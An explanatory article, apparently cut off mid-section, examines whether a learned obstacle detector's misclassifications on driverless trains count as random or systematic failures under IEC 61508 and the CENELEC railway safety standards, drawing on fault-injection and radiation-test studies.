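# Whether machine-learning errors are random or systematic failures under railway safety integrity standards

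## What do railway standards mean by random and systematic failures?

In Europe and many other countries, engineers who work on railway signalling, braking and train-control equipment follow a family of safety standards that sort failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a part has physically degraded or been disturbed, and engineers estimate how often such failures will occur. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake. It occurs whenever the conditions for it arise, and only a change to the design, process, procedures or documentation removes it. Engineers try to prevent the mistakes behind systematic failures by working in a disciplined way, and do not quantify the failures themselves.

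The safety integrity level (SIL) covers both kinds of failure. It grades the confidence a railway needs in a safety function from 1 to 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. The distinction between random and systematic failures works well enough for relays and ordinary programs, but it is harder to apply to the trained neural networks that developers of driverless trains use to look for obstacles in camera images. Such a network can miss an obstacle even when every component works and every line of code does what its programmer meant. Like a faulty program, it normally gives the same answer each time to the same image. But nobody can list in advance the images it will get wrong, so developers describe its performance with statistics, as they do for hardware.

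### The family of standards

The railway standards are based on IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable equipment in any industry. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, has adapted it for railways. EN 50126 covers the whole life of a railway system and how to derive safety requirements from hazards. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems, their hardware, and the evidence that a supplier must present before a railway accepts them. EN 50716, in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software. It replaces EN 50128, for signalling software, and EN 50657, for software on board trains, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw standards that conflict with it. A draft amendment, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify EN 50716's provisions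 on machine learning without changing the technical requirements.

CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) is the newest edition of EN 50129. It keeps the table that links SILs to failure rates. The 2018 edition remains in use alongside it until 31 May 2029 at the latest. For signalling, a supplier who complies with the three railway standards does not also have to show compliance with IEC 61508.

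The IEC publishes a parallel international set of standards and has just revised much of it. Parts 1 and 2 of the new IEC 62278 together replace the 2002 edition. Part 2, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), is a new document with methods for deriving SILs and dividing safety requirements among subsystems. IEC's other *Railway applications* (2025), numbered IEC 62425, is the second edition of the standard for electronic signalling systems.

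| Subject | European standard | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system and its life cycle | EN 50126-1 and -2 | IEC 62278-1 and -2 |
| Electronic signalling systems | EN 50129 | IEC 62425 |
| Software | EN 50716 | IEC 62279 |

### Fault, error and failure

The 2018 edition of EN 50129 (NEN, *Railway applications*, 2018) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, words that everyday English uses almost interchangeably. A fault is an abnormal condition that could lead to an error in a system. It can last for years. An error is a discrepancy between a value that the system computes, observes or measures and the true or specified value. A failure is an event in which the ability to perform as required is lost.

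Suppose that a train's on-board computer looks up its stopping distance in a braking table, by speed and gradient, and that an engineer has typed 600 metres for a downhill stretch where the train needs 900. The wrong entry is the fault. It sits in memory and does no harm until a train runs down that gradient at that speed. The computer then works with 600 metres, and this wrong value is the error. The train starts to brake 300 metres too late, and this is the failure. (Anyone who moves between the documents should know that CENELEC uses "error" differently in EN 50716, for the mistake in the development process. There the error is the engineer's typing slip, and it comes before the fault.)

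A relay, by contrast, can fail because a part wears out. This electrically operated switch has to release when the computer cuts its current so that the brakes go on, but damp gets in, a part corrodes, and one day the relay sticks. No one could have predicted when. Most of the other relays from the same batch still work, and a fitter can fix the fault by installing a new relay of the same type. Installing a new computer would not fix the braking table, because the new computer would carry the same wrong entry. Every other train in the fleet has that entry too and will brake late in the same place until someone corrects the number, which fixes the failure permanently.

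### The two definitions

IEC 61508-4, the definitions part of the parent standard, makes the same distinction in more general terms. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operational procedures, documentation or another relevant factor can eliminate it. A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" and results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, adopts the definition of systematic failure from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-4.

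In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Morgan (2018) called both definitions mystifying and thought the one for random hardware failure incomplete. Morgan's example was a few stray photons flipping a bit in memory. The flip happens at a random time and has a physical cause, but nothing in the chip has degraded. It still seems sensible to count this as a random hardware failure, so the term has to cover disturbance of the hardware as well as wear.

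The wording also varies between documents, which could matter for a borderline case. EN 50129 defines a random fault as the "unpredictable occurrence of a fault", with no mention of hardware. Its annex on SILs emphasises hardware, relating random failure integrity to random faults, "in particular random hardware faults", which result from the finite reliability of components. Outside the railways, IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, defines the term much more widely. A random failure there may depend on time or on demand, and the examples include human slips through tiredness or inattention. A note in CENELEC's EN 50716 reads "Any fault in software is systematic", while a hardware fault can be either random or systematic.

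Hardware can fail systematically. Under EN 50129, systematic faults come from human errors at any stage of a system's life, including specification, manufacture, installation and maintenance. If a designer picks a relay with too low a current rating, the relay burns out because of that choice, and a replacement of the same type will burn out too. *Safety Intergrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guidance note for the railway industry from Abbott Risk Consulting, offers a practical test that counts a failure as systematic if nothing breaks or wears out and the failure is repeatable under the same conditions. The requirement that nothing breaks is too strict, because it would exclude the burnt-out relay, whose failure is systematic because it is repeatable.

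### How each kind enters a SIL

A SIL belongs to a function, such as braking when something blocks the track, not to a piece of equipment. The railway duty holder, the body accountable for operating the railway, first sets a tolerable rate for each hazard. The supplier then divides that rate among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. Each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the highest hourly rate of dangerous failures the railway allows for that function. A table in EN 50129 converts the TFFR into a SIL. The right-hand column of the table below restates the TFFR bands as average hours between dangerous failures.

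| TFFR, per hour and per function | SIL | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 4 | over 100 million, up to 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | over 10 million, up to 100 million |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | over 1 million, up to 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | over 100,000, up to 1 million |

A safety-related function with a TFFR above 10⁻⁵ per hour falls under basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. If the target is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the supplier has to divide the function into independent sub-functions or, where that is impossible, meet at least the SIL 4 measures and add other technical or operational protection. Abbott Risk Consulting warn that engineers may use the table to find the SIL from a tolerable rate but must not use it to derive a failure rate from a SIL.

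To meet the SIL, the supplier must then deal with random and systematic failures separately. For random failures, engineers calculate how often the dangerous event would occur. They collect component failure rates, from field data where possible, and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would produce the event. The resulting rate must not exceed the TFFR.

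For systematic failures, the supplier follows a set of measures that become more demanding as the SIL rises, rather than calculating a failure rate. Some measures are organisational. A designer may not also be the validator, who judges whether the system fulfils its safety requirements, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 the validator may not report to the project manager. Other measures are technical, and the tables in the standards mark design and testing methods as recommended, highly recommended or mandatory for each level. Tolerable failure rates differ tenfold between one SIL and the next, but EN 50716 requires the same software techniques for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 as for SIL 4. This suggests that the techniques were not derived from the rates.

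Abbott Risk Consulting gives the example of a train-door controller whose door-release and traction-enable functions need SIL 4. The supplier uses fault tree analysis to show that the hardware fails dangerously no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. All the controller's systematic failures are failures of its embedded software, so the supplier also shows that a competent team developed the software using techniques suitable for SIL 4.

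Under EN 50129, a supplier must both meet the rate target and follow all the measures to achieve the SIL. The TFFR starts as a limit on the function's dangerous failures whatever their cause, and the text in NEN's edition acknowledges that the causes can be both systematic and random. Oddly, though, the supplier counts only the random failures when demonstrating that the function stays within that limit. Systematic failures count as zero because, once the supplier has followed the measures for the SIL, they "need not to be reconsidered".

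Abbott Risk Consulting describe that zero as a way to leave software out of the calculation, since software does fail. They also expect that if a team has followed the measures properly, the rate of systematic failures will lie within the band for the SIL. Some railway projects enter the worst rate in the band as the software's failure probability. The guidance calls this practice not unreasonable but says the software standard does not support it.

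### Why systematic failures get no number

EN 50129 states that "it is not feasible to quantify systematic failures" but gives little argument for this. The reasoning can be reconstructed from how component failure rates are estimated. If many copies of a relay run for many hours and a few stick, the number of stuck relays per relay-hour is a usable estimate for the next relay of that type. A design mistake can't be counted this way because every copy shares it, so a thousand trains with the same braking table amount to one sample. It is also hard to apply the frequency of mistakes on one project to the next with much confidence, because the people, the requirements and the design have all changed.

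Inspection cannot settle the matter either. CENELEC concedes in the introduction to EN 50716 that there is no known way to prove a complex safety-related program free of faults, particularly specification and design faults. Running the system and waiting for failures is impractical for the strictest targets in the table. Abbott Risk Consulting estimates that demonstrating a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take roughly 10¹⁰ hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about a million years.

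These are all difficulties in finding the failure rate. Whether a deterministic program has a failure rate at all is a different question, but the guidance conflates the two when it attributes the lack of a method to software having no random element.

According to ISO/IEC, engineers built safety functions only in hardware before programmable systems came into use, and functional safety was mainly about the likelihood and consequences of random hardware failures. As more safety functions moved into software, attention shifted to the failures that people introduce during design and development.

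### Failures per hour and failures on demand

The rates in the table have a precise meaning. If *T* is the time at which an item fails, EN 50129 defines its failure rate at time *t* as

$$\lambda(t)=\lim_{\Delta t\to 0}\frac{P(t<T\le t+\Delta t\mid T>t)}{\Delta t}$$

The failure rate is the probability that an item fails in the next short interval, given that it has worked until now, divided by the length of the interval. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a working item has about one chance in a million of failing during the next hour. Where distance or the number of operating cycles matters more than time, engineers may express the rate per unit of distance or per cycle instead.

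An hourly failure rate suits a function that works continuously, like the steering of a car. An airbag does nothing until there is a crash, so its natural measure is the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508 has a set of SIL bands for each measure, and a draft of its next vocabulary part, IEC (2025), has separate entries for low-demand, high-demand and continuous modes. Low demand commonly means no more than one demand a year. A year has roughly 10⁴ hours, so the low-demand bands are 10⁴ times the hourly ones, and SIL 1 runs from 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ per demand.

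The railway table has only the hourly column. A note beneath it in NEN's edition explains the choice: one column leaves less room for ambiguity, engineers can model any on-demand system as a continuous one, and most modern signalling works continuously anyway. For rare demands the conversion is a multiplication:

dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

For hardware on standby, the probability of failure on demand comes from an hourly rate, because the hardware fails while it waits and the demand only reveals the failure. Suppose a standby relay sticks at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a fitter tests it every 1,000 hours. A stuck relay then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the chance that the relay is stuck when a demand comes is about 10⁻⁶ × 500, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. But a function can also have a probability of failure on demand when nothing decays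 between demands, and a learned detector is such a function.

### A learned detector on a driverless train

A learned detector is a trained neural network that reports whether an obstacle or signal is present in sensor data. Given an image, the network multiplies the brightness values of the pixels by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this through many layers to produce a score. A score near 1 means "obstacle on the track", a score near 0 means "clear", and the detector reports an obstacle whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The network may have millions of weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer and are fixed once training ends.

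Training chooses them. Developers collect images of track with and without obstacles, and people label each image. The training program begins with arbitrary weights, runs some images through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the discrepancy. It goes through the whole collection many times. Write *f*(*x*; *w*) for the score of image *x* under weights *w*, *y* for the correct label, and *L* for a penalty that grows as the score departs from the label. Training then searches for weights that make

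$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

small. This is an average over the *n* images that the developers happened to collect. A low average does not require a low penalty on every one of them, and it guarantees nothing about images that nobody collected. ISO/IEC make the same observation about learned functions in general: observation of data shapes them more than a specification does, and if the training data omit important cases, the resulting model is incorrect.

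After training, the developers freeze the weights, measure the detector's performance on images kept out of the training set, and install it. On the train, the detector only applies the frozen weights, so the same pixels produce the same score if the computer carries out the operations the same way each time. The pixels vary because light, rain, dirt on the lens and the shape of the obstacle rarely repeat exactly.

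A misclassification is a wrong output from a learned detector when the hardware is healthy and the surrounding software is correctly coded. It can be a false alarm, which stops the train unnecessarily, or a missed obstacle, which is dangerous. Developers can move the detector's threshold to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but they can't eliminate both that way.

Now put a camera-based obstacle detector on a driverless train and let it command the brakes. One approach of the train to one real obstacle is an encounter. It usually covers many camera frames, and a miss in a frame or two does no harm, so long as the detector reports the obstacle in time for the train to stop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the train has one encounter per 1,000 operating hours and that the detector misses the obstacle in one encounter out of 1,000. Then

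10⁻³ encounters per hour × 10⁻³ misses per encounter = 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour

or one missed obstacle per million operating hours on average. Neither input is a property of the network alone. The miss probability is an average over the operating profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in service, and a foggier line would give a different figure for exactly the same weights.

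It matters which of these numbers a supplier quotes, because the per-encounter figure looks one SIL better than the hourly one. A tolerable rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is at the strictest end of the SIL 1 band in the railway table, while 10⁻³ per demand is at the strictest end of SIL 2 in the low-demand bands of IEC 61508. The railway standards do not permit comparison with the low-demand bands, and a train in regular service would have several encounters a year, which is too many to count as low demand.

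Classifying the 10⁻⁶ is harder. An obstacle missed on healthy hardware could be a random failure, like the corroded relay, a systematic failure, like the wrong braking table, or neither. The choice doesn't affect how many obstacles the train misses, but it changes what the supplier has to show. If missed obstacles are random failures, the supplier adds the figure to the rates for sticking relays and dead processors and compares the total with the TFFR. If they are systematic failures, the supplier leaves the figure out of the sum and has to show compliance with development measures that CENELEC drew up with ordinary software in mind.

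## By those definitions, what kind of failure is a misclassification?

A learned detector can give a wrong answer for many reasons, not all of which belong in the same failure class. A missed obstacle is a random hardware failure if the cause was a stray particle flipping a bit in the memory that holds the weights. If the detector misses a fallen tree because the developers never collected images of fallen trees, nothing on the train has broken, and the miss looks much more like the wrong braking table. Each verdict below comes from applying the two IEC definitions to a single case.

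| What goes wrong | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in weight memory or accelerator | Random | A physical disturbance hits one train at an unpredictable time. Reloading the weights or replacing the part cures it. |
| Sensor degradation | Random, as a failure of the camera | Parts age at unpredictable times, and a new camera of the same type restores the image. |
| Sensor noise | Systematic, with reservations | The noise varies by chance, but the camera works as specified. Only a design change helps. |
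| Bug in inference code | Systematic | This is an ordinary software fault, present in every copy. |
| Missing training cases | Systematic | The gap dates from development, and every copy of the weights shares its effects. |
| Wrong labels | Systematic | People made a mistake during development, and training built it into the weights. |
| Unlucky training seed | Systematic | Chance played its part once, before release. Every train then carries the same result. |
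| Changed surroundings | Systematic | New hardware of the same type does not help. Retraining or new operating limits may. |

A wrong answer counts as a misclassification only if the hardware is healthy and the software is correctly coded, which excludes errors caused by bit flips, worn cameras and coding bugs. If a coding bug swaps the image's red and blue channels before the network receives it, the scores will be unreliable on every train until someone fixes the code. The hardware faults, by contrast, are examples of random failures in a learned detector.

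### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

A detector on a train would normally run on an accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications at once. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated a common type in enough detail to follow a single bit through it. The chip loads weights into a grid of units and passes image values across it. Each unit multiplies a value by its weight and adds the product to a running sum, and a 32-bit register called the accumulator collects the total for each column. The chip then scales the total down to eight bits, applies a simple curve, and passes the result to the next layer.

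Suppose a total should be 1,000 and the chip divides totals by 32, so the next layer should receive 31. If a particle flips the lowest bit, the total becomes 1,001 and the next layer still receives 31. If the particle flips the bit worth 1,048,576, the chip cuts the result off at 127, the largest value a signed eight-bit number can hold, and the next layer receives about four times the correct value. Even then, the final score may stay on the same side of the threshold, because the network may multiply the value by a very small weight or use it in a negative sum that it turns into zero.

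Jonckers and colleagues measured how often a flipped bit changes a network's answer. They ran each image once without a fault and then repeatedly with one bit flipped, choosing the bit and the moment at random. For a simple three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, a flip in the accumulator changed the answer up to about 25% of the time. For LeNet, a small network of a type better suited to images, the highest rate was about 2.5% on the same digits and 30% on small colour photographs.

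They attribute the tenfold drop to greater redundancy in LeNet, and the later rise mainly to its lower accuracy on the photographs (70.8%, compared with 98.6% on the digits). If the top scores are close, a small numerical error is enough to change the predicted class. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the images and the accuracy together, so it can't separate their effects.

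The rate of wrong answers from hardware faults is therefore a product:

wrong answers per hour = bit flips per hour × probability that a flip changes the answer

The chip and its surroundings determine how often bits flip, but the trained network strongly affects the probability that a flip matters. A supplier who retrains the detector may therefore have to measure that probability again, even if every component on the train stays the same. (According to the ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, which India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), research has found deep networks to have a low vulnerability to such faults. The figures of 25% and 30% do not contradict this, since they are for the most vulnerable register.)

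The effect of a flip also depends on the number it corrupts. Many networks use a 32-bit floating-point format, in which each number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2 into 0. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to estimate failure probabilities with fewer experiments. It groups the numbers in a layer into ranges where a given flip has similar effects, then runs most of the test injections on ranges that are common and hard to predict.

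They checked the method on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough for them to inject all 9,437,184 possible faults. The sampling method needed only 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, and its average errors stayed within the target of one percentage point. Ordinary sampling theory works here because the engineers have defined every possible fault in advance and can draw from that set at random, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the images that a train's camera will take.

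Both experiments flipped one bit at a time, but real hardware faults often corrupt results in other ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used over three million simulator hours to inject faults into the logic gates of a graphics processor. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and some faults turned results into zeros, infinities or values that are not numbers. A supplier who tests only single-bit flips could get the failure probability wrong, although the failures would still be random.

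### Thirty-nine birds in a row

Simulations cannot show how often faults occur in a real machine. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a working accelerator board with no special radiation protection in a proton beam while it classified photographs from a set of ten. The program or operating system stopped seven times and needed anything from a restart to a power cycle. In two other events, the board kept running but gave wrong answers.

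In the longer of these events, the board classified 61 images correctly and then output "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten photographs showed a bird. The outputs kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program reported no error, the memory test before the run had passed, and the power readings were normal. The sequence ended only because of a scheduled reload of the accelerator, so nobody knows how long it would have continued.

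A similar fault on a driverless train could make the detector output "clear" for every frame of an encounter with an obstacle. Requiring several detections before braking, or several misses before ignoring an object, would not help, because the detector would be wrong on every frame. Like the stuck standby relay, the fault would do no harm until a demand came. Memon and colleagues recommend checking what the machine outputs as well as whether it is running. A train could do this by regularly giving its detector a stored picture of an obstacle and braking if the output is "clear".

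The beam test also shows how to calculate a rate for such failures. Memon and colleagues counted each run of wrong answers as one event, since 39 wrong "bird" answers from one corrupted state are one failure. They divided the number of events by the number of protons per square centimetre to get a cross section, which works like the area of a target. With the wider of their two beams, two events in about 1.23 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre gave a cross section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. Multiplying the cross section by the number of particles that arrive per square centimetre per hour gives the number of events per hour.

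At an illustrative rate of ten equally damaging particles per square centimetre per hour, the board would start giving silent wrong answers about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The healthy detector in the running example misses about 600 times as often, at 10⁻⁶ per hour. The hardware figure is very rough. It rests on only two events, so the 95% interval for the cross section runs from 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the experimenters could not tell which component had failed. But more beam time would narrow the interval and give a failure rate of the kind that engineers already put into fault trees.

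### Worn cameras and noisy images

A camera can also fail at random. Its lens coating may cloud over, or some of its pixels may stop working, so the detector receives a poor image. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, treats sensor failures much like those in any other safety system. They can be random or systematic, and existing standards such as IEC 61508 can govern the sensor's design.

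Learned detectors complicate the matter because they tend to get worse gradually as the image does. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) tested two versions of the YOLO object detector on a small computer, with faults injected into their input. On the object-detection task, they kept 89.1% and 91.5% of their detections on average, and the weaker version's lowest figure was 70.2%. There may be no clear moment when a clouding camera "fails", because the detector misses a few obstacles at first and more later. How many it misses depends partly on the network.

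A single missed detection can have both a random and a systematic cause. If the camera lens clouds over at an unpredictable time, that is a random failure. But if the developers knew that lenses cloud over and neither trained the detector on cloudy images nor told maintenance staff when to replace the lens, that omission is a systematic failure. An analyst would have to enter the camera's failure rate in the fault tree and also address the omission as a design or maintenance fault.

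Noise is different because it occurs even in a camera that meets its specification. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies by chance, so two photographs of the same fence post, taken a moment apart, differ slightly. If the detector's threshold is 0.5 and the two images score 0.51 and 0.49, the detector reports the post once and misses it once. It would be odd to call this a random hardware failure when no hardware has degraded or needs repair, but it is not a clear example of a systematic failure either.

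### Does the same image always give the same answer?

A systematic failure must have a deterministic relation to its cause. Misclassifications arguably meet this condition when a network no longer learns in service, because its weights are frozen and it is a fixed mathematical function. If it gives a wrong answer to an image today, it will give the same wrong answer to the identical image next year. Pai (2025) gives this reason for calling such errors systematic in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, which analyses an aircraft braking system that uses a neural network to look for No Entry signs at airports. ISO/IEC likewise describe many trained models as deterministic, even though their outputs can seem probabilistic in a complicated environment.

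There are exceptions, because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves the number unchanged, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, and some programs add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can push a score of 0.5000001 below a threshold of 0.5.

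Some designs deliberately use randomness. One technique switches off randomly chosen parts of the network on each run and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Another adds random noise to the image several times and averages the results. A detector may also give different outputs for the same image if it keeps a memory of earlier frames or continues to learn in service.

This variation does not turn a misclassification into a random hardware failure, because the hardware still works as designed. Developers can also remove most of the variation by fixing the order of the additions, starting the random-number generator from the same point each time, and freezing the weights. For a detector with memory, the input is the whole sequence of frames, and the same sequence gives the same answers. Only a design that draws its random numbers from a physical source would fail the determinism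 test, and a supplier of a safety function has little reason to choose such a design.

### Is there a definite cause?

The definition requires a cause as well as determinism. Often there is an obvious candidate in the training data. If the developers collected images only between April and October, the detector was trained without any snow-covered obstacles and may classify one as "clear". The IET regards the quality and completeness of data sets as a potentially significant source of systematic failures.

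Wrong labels work in a similar way. Suppose the people who labelled the images marked crouching track workers as "clear" because they mistook them for equipment boxes. The training program then penalises the right answer for these images. The more closely the network learns its examples, the more consistently it will miss crouching workers. Much like the typing slip in the braking table, this is a human mistake during development with a repeatable result on every train.

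The training seed is the number that starts the random-number generator from which the training program draws its initial weights. Different seeds lead to different final weights even if the images and labels stay the same. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that training searches for good weights in local steps and can end at many different sets of weights. Ten detectors trained from ten different seeds might each miss a slightly different handful of obstacles.

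Misses caused by an unlucky random seed are systematic failures, because the developers drew the seed only once and every train in the fleet carries the resulting weights. All of the trains will miss the same obstacle in the same image. These misses fit the definition in IEC 61508 better than the one in EN 50129. IEC 61508 requires only that a systematic failure have a cause, whereas EN 50129 traces systematic faults to human errors, and starting from one seed rather than another was not a mistake. If there was a human error, it was releasing the detector without tests that would have exposed the weakness.

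Surroundings can also change after release. The railway may install a new type of fence, or a replacement camera may have slightly different electrical characteristics from the one used in training. ISO/IEC call this data drift and often trace it to training data that covered the possible inputs incompletely. Sometimes the images stay the same but the right answer changes. If the railway raises the speed limit, the train needs a longer stopping distance, so the detector may have to report an obstacle at 700 metres when 400 metres was once enough. The mismatch between the new conditions and the old design is a definite enough cause, even if the weights were adequate on the day of release.

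### Can only a modification remove it?

The IEC definition also requires that only a modification can eliminate the failure, and on this point the case for calling a misclassification systematic is strong. If a detector misses a snow-covered tree, it will miss the tree again in the same image even after the camera, the computer and every cable are replaced with new parts of the same type. Reloading the weights from the master copy would correct a flipped bit, but here it would only restore the weights that caused the miss.

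A misclassification also does not meet the definition of a random hardware failure, which must occur at an unpredictable time and result from degradation or disturbance of the hardware. By definition, a misclassification does not have such a cause. Its timing is unpredictable, since nobody knows when a snow-covered tree will fall across the line, but so is the timing of a systematic failure, such as when a train next meets the wrong entry in the braking table.

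The most obvious modification is retraining, and the most common objection to the systematic label is that retraining does not work like an ordinary repair. When designers of conventional systems add a protection against one risk, they usually try to keep it from interfering with protections against other risks. ISO/IEC warn that with a trained network, data that developers add for one risk also affects the measures against other risks. Suppose a detector misses 10 obstacles in 10,000 test encounters, the same rate of one in 1,000 as before. The developers add more images like those 10 and retrain. The new version detects 8 of the 10 but misses 6 obstacles that the old version found, so retraining has corrected most of the original misses but reduced the total only from 10 to 8.

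This is a practical problem, but it doesn't count against the classification. The definition requires that only a modification can eliminate the failure, not that every modification will succeed or avoid damage elsewhere. Programmers also introduce new bugs when they fix old ones. They can usually limit the damage because changing one line of code leaves the other lines as they were, whereas retraining can change every weight in the network. A supplier who retrains should therefore repeat all the tests, including those the old version passed.

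### Errors that no amount of training can remove

A harder objection concerns images that do not contain enough information. In thick fog, a concrete block at 300 metres and a harmless patch of shadow might produce exactly the same pixels. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that there really is an obstacle, given the image *x*. A detector that always gives the same answer to *x* must be wrong at least as often as the smaller of *p*(*x*) and 1 − *p*(*x*). Averaged over the operating profile, the lowest possible error rate is

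$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}\big]$$

If *p*(*x*) is 0.3, a detector that outputs "clear" misses an obstacle three times in ten, and one that outputs "obstacle" stops the train unnecessarily seven times in ten. No training method will produce a detector that avoids both mistakes.

This weakens Pai's argument from determinism. Pai assumes that a true function maps each image to one correct answer, so the detector always gets a given image right or always gets it wrong. No such function exists if two scenes that need different answers can produce the same image. The detector still gives that image the same answer every time, but the answer is right for one scene and wrong for the other. Because of noise, the same scene can also produce an image that the detector gets right and, a moment later, one that it gets wrong.

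One reply is that the error is irreducible only for that camera. The railway could add a radar, which might distinguish a concrete block from a shadow, or run trains slowly in fog to give the camera more time to get a clear view. These are modifications of the design and the operational procedures, and IEC's definition covers both. A sticking relay is different, even though a better design would also make sticking less common, because a fitter can cure it by installing another relay of the same type. Another camera of the same type would get no clearer a view in the fog.

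The reply works for the requirement that only a modification can remove the failure, but less well for the requirement of a deterministic relation, because the design and the scene together fix only the probability of a miss. The case for calling a miss systematic is weakest for the foggy and noisy images, and among the strongest for the snow-covered tree that nobody photographed. These cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, since a developer who sees a miss in a murky image does not know *p*(*x*) and cannot rule out that more training would have helped.

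### Where exactly is the fault?

An engineer can point to the wrong entry in the braking table, but a neural network has no such entry. A miss results from millions of weights acting together, none of which has a correct value that an inspector could look up. ISO/IEC attribute this difficulty to the lack of a specification written in advance. The choice of training data takes the specification's place, and it contains no separate statements to which anyone could trace a particular behaviour. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, go further and suggest that perception may be impossible to specify fully. People recognise a pedestrian from examples as much as from rules, and they could not write down a complete set of rules.

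The requirement on the whole function can be clear even when nobody can define an obstacle pixel by pixel, so the lack of a detailed specification doesn't rule out a fault, or therefore a systematic failure. The train must stop before it hits a fallen tree, and if it doesn't because the detector classified the track as clear, everyone will agree that the function failed. Partial rules are also possible. Salay and colleagues suggest that a rule such as "a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall" could filter out some false detections.

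Ordinary specifications also have gaps. IET give the example of a rule that no vehicle may pass a red traffic light, which looks complete but does not cover a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through. A conventional system built to that rule could behave in ways its designers did not expect. According to IET, an engineer can still trace that behaviour back to the rule, but this may be difficult or impossible with a learned system.

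Developers can often find the cause of a miss by experiment, even if they can't find it by inspection. They could retrain the detector from several seeds with the original images, and again from the same seeds with images of snow-covered trees added. If the original images always produce the miss and the larger set never does, the lack of those added images was the cause. If changing the seed is enough to remove the miss, the seed was at least part of the cause. Doing this for every miss would be expensive, and the results will sometimes be mixed. But under IEC's definition a failure only has to have a cause, even if nobody has found it yet. Engineers sometimes take months to find the cause of a crash in an ordinary program.

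Salay and colleagues made the most direct argument against treating learned components as a special case. In 2017, when the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, made no provision for machine learning, they distinguished a learned component's faults from its failures. Some of the faults are new, such as a badly chosen training set or network layout. But these faults can only make the component give a wrong output for some input, and most software failures also take that form. They concluded that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis applied.

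The argument supports the systematic label because the railway software standard classes every software fault as systematic. It does not show that learned and conventionally programmed components are alike in other respects, and Salay and colleagues did not claim they were. In the same paper, they warned that a learned component seldom works perfectly even on its test data, so a designer must assume it will sometimes fail. A programmer who discovers wrong outputs can usually find and correct the fault before release. The developers of the detector in the running example, however, would release it knowing that it misses about one obstacle in every 1,000 encounters, without knowing which ones it will miss.

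## What do the published standards and safety authorities say about learned functions?

Neither the railway software standard nor the ISO/IEC technical report on AI explicitly classes misclassifications as random or systematic failures, so suppliers have to argue from the definitions. CENELEC advises against machine learning at every SIL. ISO/IEC and the French railway safety authority describe evidence that might justify its use, and they come closer than CENELEC does to treating a missed obstacle as an event with a probability.

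### An entry about fault correction

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the parent standard, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. The table has no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1, but marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 up. This could be read as advice against a learned obstacle detector.

The entry concerns programs that predict or correct faults in the safety system itself. For example, if a train has two speed sensors and one starts to give odd readings, such a program might work out which sensor is wrong, replace its readings with an estimate, and let the train carry on. An obstacle detector does a different job, and it can miss a fallen tree even when the system has no fault to correct.

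This reading is supported by the neighbouring lines in the table, which cover retrying a failed operation, continuing with a reduced service, and reconfiguring a system while it runs. ISO/IEC go through the table line by line and explain how most of the techniques would apply to AI. For fault correction, they note only that the entry is under review for future editions.

### Not recommended at any SIL

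EN 50716 applies more directly to the detector. EN 50128, its predecessor for signalling software, had an entry on AI for fault correction, which CENELEC broadened in EN 50716 to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

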